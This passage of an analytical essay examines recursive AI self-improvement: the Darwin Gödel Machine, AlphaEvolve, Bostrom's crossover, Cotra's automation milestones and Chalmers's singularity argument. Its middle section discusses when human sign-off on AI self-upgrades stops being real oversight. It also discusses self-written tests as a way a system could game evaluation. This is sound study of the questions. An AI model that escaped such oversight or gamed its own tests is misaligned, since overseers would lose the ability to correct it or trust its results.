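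Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid the decline. The first is an endless series of systems, each of which trusts the next on a condition that always holds, although none of them can prove that it always will. However, these systems also prove something that is false as far as anyone knows, such as that standard set theory contains a contradiction. The second construction adds an unknown number k to the rules. The parent trusts its successor if k is above zero, but what the successor proves about k holds only for k − 1. Since k can be arbitrarily large, the trust never has to end. However, the parent can't prove that k is above zero, and it's unclear what k would mean to a real agent. Both constructions show that the obstacle can be avoided, but neither is a sensible way for an AI to think.

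Another option is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It sketches a proof that an agent that chooses its whole plan of behaviour at once, by expected utility, never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend on what it does and not how it thinks. This is because, for any plan that includes self-modification, some other plan produces the same behaviour without it.

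The paper describes this result as unsatisfying, because the agent never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee. It gives a similar result for an agent that makes one decision at a time, but only under "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". An agent that can already pick the best of all possible plans is also a poor model for studying augmentation, because it has nothing to gain by becoming more intelligent. Real systems do have something to gain, because their computing power is limited.

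In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin revisits the proposal that every change a system makes to itself should come with a proof, which has become more realistic as software verification and language models have improved. This seems most promising for narrow properties, such as a guarantee that the system never sends data over the internet. It is much harder to state formally, let alone prove, that a change makes a system more intelligent. Designers could also put the program that checks the proofs beyond the system's reach and trust it themselves, but then the system could never improve the checker.

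The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, because the value of a rewrite depends on later rewrites, which in turn depend on later proofs. Schmidhuber's theorem covers only the changes that the machine makes. It doesn't guarantee that the machine will make many, and the machine may have to pass up good ones because it can't establish that its future self will be reliable. Yampolskiy mentions another problem, the "procrastination paradox", in which a system may put off a change forever because making it tomorrow looks as good as making it today.

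A system can still control its own augmentation, since the control definition doesn't require guarantees. But the lack of guarantees makes control much less safe, because a system that can't prove its successor is trustworthy must either accept the risk or stay as it is.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues accepted the risk and replaced the proofs with tests. Their system consists of coding agents that each combine a language model with ordinary program code. The agents rewrite this code, often called scaffolding, which gives the model its tools and organises its work.

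In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent analyses the logs of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent tries ten tasks to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it joins the archive and takes a longer test. It doesn't have to beat its parent, because a change that looks bad at first may lead to improvements later.

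The experiment ran for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, where agents solve problems in real software projects, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. A run on this benchmark took about two weeks. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements were ones a sensible engineer might suggest. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while later agents could read selected lines and replace short passages. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and chose the best.

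The improvements carried over to another language model. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model into the same scaffolding, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. They also tested a version in which only the original agent could make changes, and it improved at first and then levelled off. This is decent evidence of recursion, as it suggests that the better agents were also better at finding further improvements. A version without an archive also did worse, since one bad edit made the next improvement harder. Yampolskiy had warned that small errors might build up over generations in this way.

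The researchers chose the benchmarks, and the agents couldn't alter the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Most importantly, the language model never changed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) therefore treats the agents' code as part of the changing system, but the language model and test results as outside resources.

This puts the Darwin Gödel Machine in much the same position as Engelbart's team. It improved its tools and working methods, but it couldn't change the component that comes up with most of the ideas. It controls the augmentation of its scaffolding, which is more than any compiler does, but not of the intelligence inside. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training program to produce a new language model, which they didn't try because of the cost and complexity.

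### AlphaEvolve and the systems of 2026

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a more powerful tool but a weaker example of self-improvement, because the programs it improves are usually not its own. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system in which a language model alters the better programs in a population and an evaluator scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a human programmer supplies the instructions, the first program and the evaluator.

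Choosing the goal can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve could still contribute indirectly to its own improvement. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists several uses for it, including scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication, the operation that language models spend much of their time on. Faster matrix multiplication makes it cheaper to train the next language model, which could then power a better AlphaEvolve. But people have to choose the target, install the result and train the model, so Google is a better candidate than AlphaEvolve for something that controls its own augmentation.

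Other systems are closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, also from 2025, edits its entire codebase and lets the best agent so far make the next change, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants do, because an agent with a mediocre score may still produce good ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects their results. The Self-Improving Coding Agent went from 17 to 53 per cent on a random selection of SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, built by Wang and colleagues, reached 56.7 per cent on a set of 60 tasks. In 2026, Liu and colleagues reported 78.3 per cent on SWE-bench tasks, also on a set of 60, and 93.3 per cent on Polyglot.

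Those last two SWE-bench scores amount to 34 and 47 of 60 tasks solved. The difference can't be attributed to self-modification alone, because the systems used different language models, and a better model scores higher regardless of the software around it. Measuring what self-modification adds requires comparing the first and last agents with the same model, as Zhang and colleagues did.

The systems also differ in which parts they can change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as making the modification procedure itself editable. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Dream-RSI, a 2026 system, reverses the Darwin Gödel Machine's approach by keeping the coding agent fixed and improving the strategy for exploring new ideas. It does this by running simulations based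 on records of earlier discoveries.

A system with an editable modification procedure can change how it changes itself, but the procedure is only as good as the ideas that go into it. If those ideas come from a language model that the system can't retrain, the system still faces the limit that stopped Engelbart.

### Computing power, approval and the choice of test

Yampolskiy calls recursive self-improvement "direct" when the system itself is responsible for all modifications. He contrasts this with human scientists using ever better software to build ever better AI, which is indirect because the scientists stay the same. But "responsible for all modifications" could mean that the system designs every change, or that it needs no help from anyone.

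The stricter reading would rule out almost everything, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, because people paid for the computers that ran it. A power company supplies a hospital without controlling the surgery, but supplying resources becomes a form of control when the supplier can attach conditions. Zhang and colleagues set their system to run for 80 rounds, so they controlled how long it could keep improving, though not what it did in each round.

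Human approval is a more difficult case. Suppose an AI designs all its own upgrades, but an engineer has to sign off on each one. Strictly, the AI has not crossed the threshold, because it can't carry out its plans alone. But if the engineer can't follow the designs and approves everything, she only delays each upgrade briefly. She has real control only if she understands enough to refuse a bad upgrade and her refusal would stop it. Researchers supervised the Darwin Gödel Machine more loosely. Its agents modified themselves automatically, but the researchers confined it to an isolated environment, monitored the changes and kept a record that let them undo any of them.

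People also set the test in these experiments. That alone doesn't remove control, since a student who prepares for an exam somebody else wrote still plans her own studying. Even the Gödel machine starts with a measure of utility that its designers chose.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, though, also uses the benchmark to identify which changes worked. Without it, the agents could still propose features, but the system could not distinguish good ones from bad ones. The Gödel machine does this itself by proving a theorem. So in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a human-built test outside the agents does part of what a planner normally does.

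Letting the agents write the test wouldn't be enough, since they could write an easy one. Yampolskiy points out the deeper problem that no change is strictly an improvement. One version of a system may be better at chess and another at poker, so somebody has to decide which matters more. Nobody knows how to test intelligence far above the tester's own level, either. A system called AIDE² keeps a change it makes to itself only after a hidden evaluation. This makes an improvement harder to fake, but the final judgement still depends on an outside test.

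The control definition should probably allow outside tests to check the result, but require that the system can judge for itself, at least roughly, which changes are worth making. If it can't, the people who run the tests are doing an essential part of the planning.

### Understanding a design or just finding changes that work

This requirement raises the question of how well a system must understand itself. Yampolskiy distinguishes searching through possible programs from having enough scientific competence to engineer a replacement. He counts the Gödel machine as search, which is a little unfair because every change it makes comes with a reason. Evolution by random mutation is a clearer example of search.

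Systems like AlphaEvolve fall somewhere in between, because a language model does not propose changes at random. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examines 121 runs of four similar systems on problems in mathematics and programming. The systems were improving solutions to these problems, not themselves, but how they searched is still informative.

Much of the editing did not seem to involve understanding. The most common kind of edit was adjusting a number. About 30 per cent of the lines that the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier, and this share grew during 118 of the 121 runs.

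Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and adjusted only their numbers, using a standard method and 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, this equalled or beat the best program from the complete run. On one geometry problem, a full run of 100 rounds scored 0.521, while adjusting the numbers in one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886. For two of the four systems, solutions to at least 30 per cent of the programming problems did well on the public tests but failed to carry over to the private ones.

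But changes to a program's structure, though much rarer, were more likely to raise the score. And when Pelleriti and colleagues reran the requests behind 36 breakthroughs ten times each, the language models almost never wrote the same program again but typically recovered about three-quarters of the original score. So the models had some idea of what would work and weren't just making lucky mutations, although they may have been recalling known solutions instead of reasoning about the problem.

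The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) tries to base a self-modifying agent's changes on better evidence. In earlier systems, each change typically responded to one attempt at one task. This system compares results across tasks and family lines to find out what effect each inherited change had, as Gregor Mendel did with peas. The method is still trial and error, but it brings the agent closer to a usable model of what makes it capable.

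A system can improve one part of itself without understanding all of itself at once, just as engineers plan improvements to neural networks that they only partly understand. Complete self-understanding may be impossible. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, as Yampolskiy observes, and a system that makes itself more complex might lose whatever understanding it had. He calls this the "Munchausen obstacle", after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

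A reasonable standard is that the system can predict, better than chance, which changes will help. Researchers could check this by asking a system to rank its proposed changes, testing all of them, and comparing the results with the ranking. A system that did well would have a usable self-model even if it couldn't explain its choices, while random mutation would fail the test.

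## How much of the improvement must come from the system

A system might predict quite well which changes to itself will help and still contribute very little to its own improvement. Its engineers might find nine improvements for every one that it finds, and buy the computers that test them all. Control over augmentation therefore comes in degrees, and it isn't obvious how much of the improvement must come from the system. The best-known threshold comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though Bostrom used it to explain how fast an AI might improve, not to define the singularity.

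### Bostrom's crossover

Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which a system's own actions, rather than other people's work on it, drive most of its improvement. It belongs to an equation for how fast the system's intelligence, I, increases:

rate of change of I = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so if it doubles, the same effort produces half as much progress. Recalcitrance can fall as well as rise. Bostrom compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last few pieces are easy again.

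The effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. Crossover happens when the system contributes more than the other two combined.

Suppose people contribute 100 units of effort a year and never any more. The system contributes as many units as it has intelligence, starting at 10, and recalcitrance stays at 10. Then

I' = (100 + I)/10

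and the solution is I = 110e^(t/10) − 100, where t is the time in years.

| Year | Intelligence | Points gained per year | Share of effort from the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 9% |
| 3 | 48 | 15 | 33% |
| 6 | 100 | 20 | 50% |
| 9 | 171 | 27 | 63% |
| 12 | 265 | 37 | 73% |
| 20 | 713 | 81 | 88% |

Crossover comes after about six years, but the yearly gain keeps rising at the same rate before and after it, about 10.5 per cent every year. As a percentage of the system's intelligence, the yearly gain falls from 110 per cent at the start to 20 per cent at crossover and 11 per cent in year 20.

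The feedback begins before crossover. Without its own work, the system would gain 10 points a year and reach 70 in year six. It reaches 100, so its own work has added 30 points.

Bostrom's own example is much more explosive, but it also has no sudden change at crossover. In it, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and outside effort alone would double the system's capability every 18 months. On paper, capability reaches infinity 18 months after crossover. But the doublings shorten steadily, from 13.3 and 10.5 months for the last two before crossover to 7.5, 4.7 and 2.7 months for the first three after it.

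In the worked example, making the system 10 per cent more intelligent raises the total effort that goes into improving it by 0.9 per cent in year 0, 5 per cent at crossover and 8.8 per cent in year 20. Bostrom therefore went too far when he wrote that crossover fundamentally changes the dynamic because any increase in the system's capability then brings a proportional increase in that effort.

The share of progress that depends on outsiders does change. If everyone else stopped work in year 0, the system's progress would fall from 11 points a year to 1. In year 6 it would fall from 20 to 10, and in year 20 from 81 to 71. So it's reasonable to call crossover a threshold if the question is whether people could halt the process by withdrawing their help, though even then it marks only the halfway point. Crossover shouldn't be expected to show on a graph of capability.

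Crossover doesn't guarantee acceleration, either. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes the general form of the example as

I' = (αI + β)/k

where α is how much effort the system contributes per unit of intelligence, β is the outside effort and k is recalcitrance. If recalcitrance also rises in a straight line with intelligence, he points out, growth is only linear in the long run. For example, if recalcitrance is 10 + I/10 instead of 10, the system gains exactly 10 points a year for ever. It passes crossover after nine years and eventually does nearly all the work of improving itself, without ever speeding up.

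Bostrom discusses easy improvements running out, and thought a fast rise in intelligence was possible even if recalcitrance increased slightly, so Benthall is wrong to say that he doesn't mention the possibility of recalcitrance increasing with intelligence. Still, the example of rising recalcitrance shows that the system's share of the work differs from the speed of its progress. Whether recalcitrance rises or falls depends on the returns to research effort.

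### What a project feeds back into itself

Katja Grace found Bostrom's wording ambiguous. In *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, she restated crossover as the point when a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs.

Grace gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. If its employees spend a couple of minutes a day searching, or about 0.5 per cent of their working time, they save about 0.05 per cent of that time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Even if searching took no time at all, they would save only 0.5 per cent. To get substantial feedback, Google would have to supply a large part of what its staff depend on. Grace imagines it organising their thoughts, arranging their meals and driving their cars. If all these services improved by 10 per cent at once, the staff might become nearly 10 per cent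 more productive, and Google would have reached crossover.

Grace's restatement also changes what counts as part of the system. Bostrom counts a project's programmers as outside help, whereas Grace includes Google's staff in the project in her example. Google could therefore reach her version of crossover with every employee still at work. Her version fits a company that uses its own products to improve itself, but Bostrom's is closer to an AI gaining control over its own augmentation.

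Grace also compared two projects that start at a tenth of the size of the rest of the world and with the same growth rate. One relies on its own outputs to improve, while the rest of the world does most of the work of improving the other. The self-sufficient project takes off much sooner and more abruptly.

The system in the worked example starts at 10 and initially gains 11 points a year. A second system with the same start and initial pace but no outside help would follow I' = 1.1I. After three years, the system with help reaches 48 and the unaided one reaches 271. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the unaided system makes the same initial progress with 10 units of effort instead of 110, so it must be eleven times easier to improve. Still, two systems improving equally fast today can have very different futures, so a forecaster who knows only the pace should find out where the effort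 comes from.

Grace doubted that a project would reach crossover soon after building a human-level AI. She agreed with Bostrom that the project's success would attract money and researchers, but thought it would still be far from rivaling the rest of the world in producing useful inputs for itself. Individual projects often receive more effort without taking off. She also looked at renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980, and found surprisingly little sign of the increase in measures of technical progress. This is only one case, though she chose it before she knew the result.

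Another reason Bostrom expected a fast rise was that recalcitrance might drop around human level. An AI that could read as well as a ten-year-old, but at a machine's speed, might master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A comment under Grace's post asked why such a system wouldn't have already read most of the internet on its way to human level. This objection has held up well, since developers trained language models on huge amounts of text when the models were still far below human level, and so the easy gain from reading came early.

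### Measuring the system's share

The worked example depends on "units of effort" that nobody knows how to measure. Benthall notes that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance. *What is optimization power, formally?* objects that Bostrom's book comes closest to defining optimisation power in terms of the rate of change and recalcitrance, which are just as vague. If recalcitrance is defined as whatever value makes the equation hold, no measurement could show the equation to be wrong. Finding the crossover would also require measuring one researcher's good idea and a thousand hours of automated debugging in the same units.

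Counting the tasks that AI can automate doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 according to how far current AI automates it. But the tasks aren't equally important, and a system that could do all of them except deciding what to research would score very well.

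Ajeya Cotra's 2026 essay *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, published in Planned Obsolescence, instead bases its milestones on a thought experiment about how much output would fall if all the people in a sector disappeared. In every major sector so far, it would have fallen by 100 per cent. Ploughs and combine harvesters would sit idle without people, while removing the machines would probably cut farm yields by well over 90 per cent. The two losses add up to far more than 100 per cent because output depends on people and machines working together.

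In the worked example, by contrast, the two losses always add up to 100 per cent, which is probably its least realistic feature. When neither side can produce much alone, there may be no correct figure for each side's share of the contribution, but it still makes sense to consider what would happen if one of them left.

### The milestones of 2025 and 2026

Cotra's adequacy, parity and supremacy are three results of that thought experiment. She applies each to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power stations, for a total of six milestones. An AI could be adequate at research while people still made every chip it ran on.

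In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI had not yet reached adequacy in research, because if large teams of AI agents replaced everyone in the field, they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wrote that she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached it. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year.

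The research organisation Forethought uses the term "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", or ASARA. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe ASARA as able to substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They think it might produce far more advanced AI within months, but this forecast is not part of the definition. Another Forethought paper from the same year, which Cunningham quotes, uses the same term but includes speed in the definition. Davidson and Tom Houlden define ASARA there as AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which together do 900 times as much thinking as the researcher they replace.

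The number 30 also appears in the forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best coder. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has researchers, using 5 per cent of its computing power. A "superhuman AI researcher" must meet the same standard for the whole job of research.

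By December of that year, AI Futures (2025), the group behind the scenario, had dropped both requirements of 30 for the AI researcher. The AI now only has to match the company's best researchers, which would make all its human researchers obsolete. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the "automated coder" milestone as the point when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. This is Cotra's parity limited to coding and framed as a choice a real company could face.

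In *Import AI 460*, Jack Clark (2026) of the AI company Anthropic distinguishes two versions of recursive self-improvement. In the "maximalist" version, an AI is smart enough to "autonomously design its own successor". In the "prosaic" version, AI makes the laboratories that build it more and more productive.

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Do people remain? | Is speed part of the definition? |
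|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's adequacy | Make some progress without people | Yes, and losing them would be a catastrophe for output | No |
| Cotra's parity | Matter more to progress than people do | Yes, probably with an edge on many subtasks | No |
| Cotra's supremacy | Work better without people than with them | Only as a hindrance | No |
| ASARA, Eth and Davidson's version | Substitute for any remote researcher | Not needed for research | No |
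| ASARA, Davidson and Houlden's version | Replace each researcher with 30 systems | Not needed for research | Yes, 30 times human thinking speed |
| Superhuman coder | Do all the coding for AI research | Yes, to choose and interpret experiments | Yes, 30 times the best coder |
| Superhuman AI researcher, April 2025 | Do the best researcher's whole job | Not needed for research | Yes, 30 times the best researcher |
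| Superhuman AI researcher, December 2025 | Do the best researcher's whole job | Obsolete as researchers | No |
| Clark's maximalist version | Design its own successor | Not needed for the design | No |
| Clark's prosaic version | Make AI laboratories more productive | Yes | Yes, the speed-up must compound |

Including speed in the definition brings back some of the problems of the rate definition. If AI replaced every researcher in a laboratory one for one and worked at human speed, the laboratory would have handed over all its research to AI but would still fall short of Davidson and Houlden's ASARA by a factor of 900. Definitions that leave out speed are closer to the control definition.

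The prosaic version, by contrast, is too easy to meet. The engineers in Hal Finney's 1996 example, who used fast computers to design faster ones, would arguably have qualified. Clark thinks the prosaic version has begun at Anthropic, and gives the maximalist one a 60 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2028. His maximalist wording covers only the design of a successor, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which he wrote with Marina Favaro, describes an AI that both designs and develops its successor. This fits the control definition better because it includes carrying out the plan.

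### Whether any line would be arbitrary

Before she proposed the six milestones, Cotra had defined AI research as fully automated when firing the leading company's entire technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25 per cent. She admits that this is "a pretty arbitrary threshold".

The share required makes a big difference in the worked example. Losing all outside help would slow the system by less than half after 6 years, by less than 25 per cent after 13, and by less than 10 per cent after 22. Cotra says that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast time, as it does here. This leads to a general objection to treating control as a threshold. If the system's share rises smoothly from 9 per cent to 88, no point along the way is special, and passing 50 per cent is no reason to announce a singularity.

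The objection is right about the 25 per cent line and crossover, but it works less well against adequacy and supremacy. Even if progress is smooth, these two points aren't arbitrary, because adequacy is where progress without people stops being zero and supremacy is where people start to do more harm than good. Both may be very hard to date, but that is a problem of measurement and doesn't make them arbitrary.

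The last stretch of automation may also matter more than the rest, because the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. Suppose that developing a new AI model takes ten equally long steps, one after another, and that AI is a thousand times faster than people at every step it can do.

| Steps automated | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
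| 5 of 10 | 2 times |
| 8 of 10 | 5 times |
| 9 of 10 | 10 times |
| 10 of 10 | 1,000 times |

Automating the ninth step doubles the speed, and automating the tenth multiplies it by a hundred, so the speedup isn't proportional to the number of automated steps.

In real research, AI might get better at the last step gradually, so that people spend a month on it, then a week, then a day. Computing power can also limit the speed-up. If a twentieth of the original time is spent waiting for experiments to run on a fixed number of computers, research can never become more than 20 times faster.

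Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would speed up coding about a hundredfold but progress in AI software only fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. They estimate that a superhuman AI researcher, which would also make those decisions, would speed up progress 25-fold. The title *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* is therefore only partly fair. The forecast already assumes that bottlenecks will remove much of the speedup, and a superhuman AI researcher must by definition match the best person at any research task that would otherwise cause a delay. But these estimates are mostly educated guesses, and their group later became less optimistic about how much partial automation would help.

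Its newer model illustrates the reply to the objection. AI Futures uses the same formulas throughout, yet finds that "new dynamics emerge at certain milestones". Once AI has taken over choosing experiments as well as coding, better AI judgement leads directly to better research, which further improves the AI's judgement. Whether each round is quicker than the last depends on the model's inputs.

Removing the last human bottleneck also changes what limits the speed of improvement. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck there because AI writes code faster than people can check it. A company in that position can go faster by hiring reviewers or making their work easier. If AI systems built their successors entirely by themselves, Anthropic expects the pace to depend on how much computing power is available and how quickly more efficient ways to use it are found.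 Hiring more people would then make hardly any difference.

Even then, no system can be the source of all its own improvement. Benthall argues that an AI trying to get better at prediction will sooner or later need better hardware or better data from the outside world. It can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only until it reaches the limits of its hardware. It can't sensibly improve its starting assumptions without evidence. He concludes that an intelligence explosion through changes to algorithms alone is very unlikely. That goes too far, since a system could be a long way from these limits and have plenty of room to improve.

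### Contribution and control

All these milestones measure what the system contributes, which is not quite the same as what it controls. An AI could plan its own upgrade, pay human contractors to do nearly all the work, and cancel the contract if it disliked the result. Outside effort would far exceed its own, so it would be well short of crossover. But it would control its augmentation about as much as a patient controls an operation she chose and paid for.

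The reverse is more likely in the near future. AI might do 95 per cent of the work of building the next model while people choose the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading for something like this. The AI would be past crossover by most measures of effort, but people would be doing the planning. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many observers made this point in June 2026, when they saw a large gap between agents that answer requests from human engineers and agents that manage the whole project.

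Supremacy doesn't guarantee control either. A laboratory might employ people only to inspect each new model and reject the dangerous ones. They would slow the work, so removing them would raise productivity, meeting Cotra's condition for supremacy. But if their rejections were informed and final, the system would not control its own augmentation.

The control definition therefore requires the system to make the plan, to have whatever help it needs to carry the plan out, and to face nobody who can realistically stop it. The system doesn't have to do most of the work itself. Adequacy is the closest of Cotra's milestones to this definition, but it is slightly too strict about ability, because the AI that hires contractors would fail it, and it leaves out permission.

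Adequacy would also probably arrive unnoticed because, as Cotra points out, nobody would bother to hand research over to AI systems that were only just capable of it. A laboratory could test for it by giving a group of agents a small model and a fixed amount of computing power, then leaving them alone for several months. If their later models were better at AI research than the first one, the agents would have shown adequacy on a small scale. A failure would prove less, because Cotra thinks that barely adequate agents might need years of messy work to make any progress.

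## Whether control over augmentation leads to runaway growth

Agents that passed such a test would control their own augmentation, but they might improve by only one per cent a year. The name "singularity" fits the threshold only if an intelligence that can improve itself also becomes vastly more capable, and fairly soon. Good thought this would "unquestionably" happen. The philosopher David Chalmers worked out what else has to be true for Good to be right in a 2010 paper, *The Singularity*.

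### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues as follows:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
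4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is less dramatic than most forecasts. Each step is also conditional on the absence of "defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings in a computer. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster.

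John Searle and Ned Block had argued that even a perfect imitation of a brain might lack a mind. Chalmers replies that his argument depends only on intelligent behaviour, which would transform the world whether or not anything was conscious. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a better objection to the argument from evolution. Intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, but anyone who wonders about it must live on one of them, so its evolution on Earth is little evidence of how hard it is to produce. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to 26 commentaries, Chalmers accepted that because of such doubts the argument from evolution had a secondary role. The premise is less controversial now that AI writes much of the code at the companies that build it.

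The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible. Copying a brain isn't either, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. The engineer Igor Aleksander objected that designing something more intelligent than a person would require complete knowledge of how human minds work. Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial evolution can work without that knowledge. Engineers today train systems they can't fully explain, which supports his answer.

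Someone could still reject the second premise by claiming that people are about as intelligent as anything can be. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that limit.

### The proportionality thesis

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Chalmers starts with the first AI+ and calls the gap in intelligence between it and its creator δ. If every system in the series can build another that exceeds it by at least δ, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence. He treats δ as a ratio where necessary, because otherwise many equal steps might never add up to a large increase in intelligence.

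Runaway growth requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, then after 49 generations the latest is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total gain never reaches 22 per cent.

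Chalmers points out that the chain of increasingly intelligent systems could start below human level, with any system able to improve itself. It could therefore start with an intelligence that has just gained control over its own augmentation. That control lets the intelligence improve itself once, and the proportionality thesis, if true, would make repeated improvements add up to an intelligence explosion.

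His evidence for the thesis is thin. He says that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large returns would last through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also objects that intelligence is not the same as the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

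Both objections seem right. Chalmers didn't claim to have a knockdown argument, and in his reply he regretted that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis. He also repeated a teacher's joke from one of his talks, that a "superteacher" who taught better than any existing teacher could teach even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, probably because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and because brains have limits. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing AI is different.

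### Whether each improvement is harder than the last

Hanson made a version of the main objection in the 1998 discussion of Vinge. He argued that an engineer redesigning itself to be smarter would sensibly start with the easiest improvements, so the later ones would be harder. People who expect an explosion, he wrote, often imagine that the engineer makes itself 1 per cent smarter and then does the same again, faster, which assumes that the task stays equally hard.

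He gave several examples. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so each extra year of school eventually adds less, even though pupils have learned how to learn. Average IQ scores rose steadily during the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers made chip engineers far more productive for decades, but chips kept improving at about the same rate because the design problems got harder too. He also argued that a single rise in intelligence would cause a single jump in output, not permanently faster growth.

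These examples are good evidence that improvements get harder, but none of them involves an output that does the research itself. A better chip helps its engineers without replacing them, and an educated pupil can't be copied.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned the disagreement into a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can spend its abilities on getting more computing power or better algorithms, which increase its abilities, which it can spend again. He compares the return to k in a nuclear reactor, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to, and describes three cases:

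- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Each further gain takes exponentially more work, so even millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve little more than one.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky thought this was roughly Hanson's view.
- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1, and the first AI to get sustained returns leaves everyone else behind.

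Yudkowsky defended the third case partly with evidence from human evolution. He argued that better brains didn't become drastically harder to produce, because getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". The main weakness of the argument is that how hard a step was for natural selection may be a poor guide to how hard it would be for an engineer.

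Thorstad collects evidence for the opposite view. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Progress slowed because earlier researchers had already made the easy discoveries. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject, whoever studies it.

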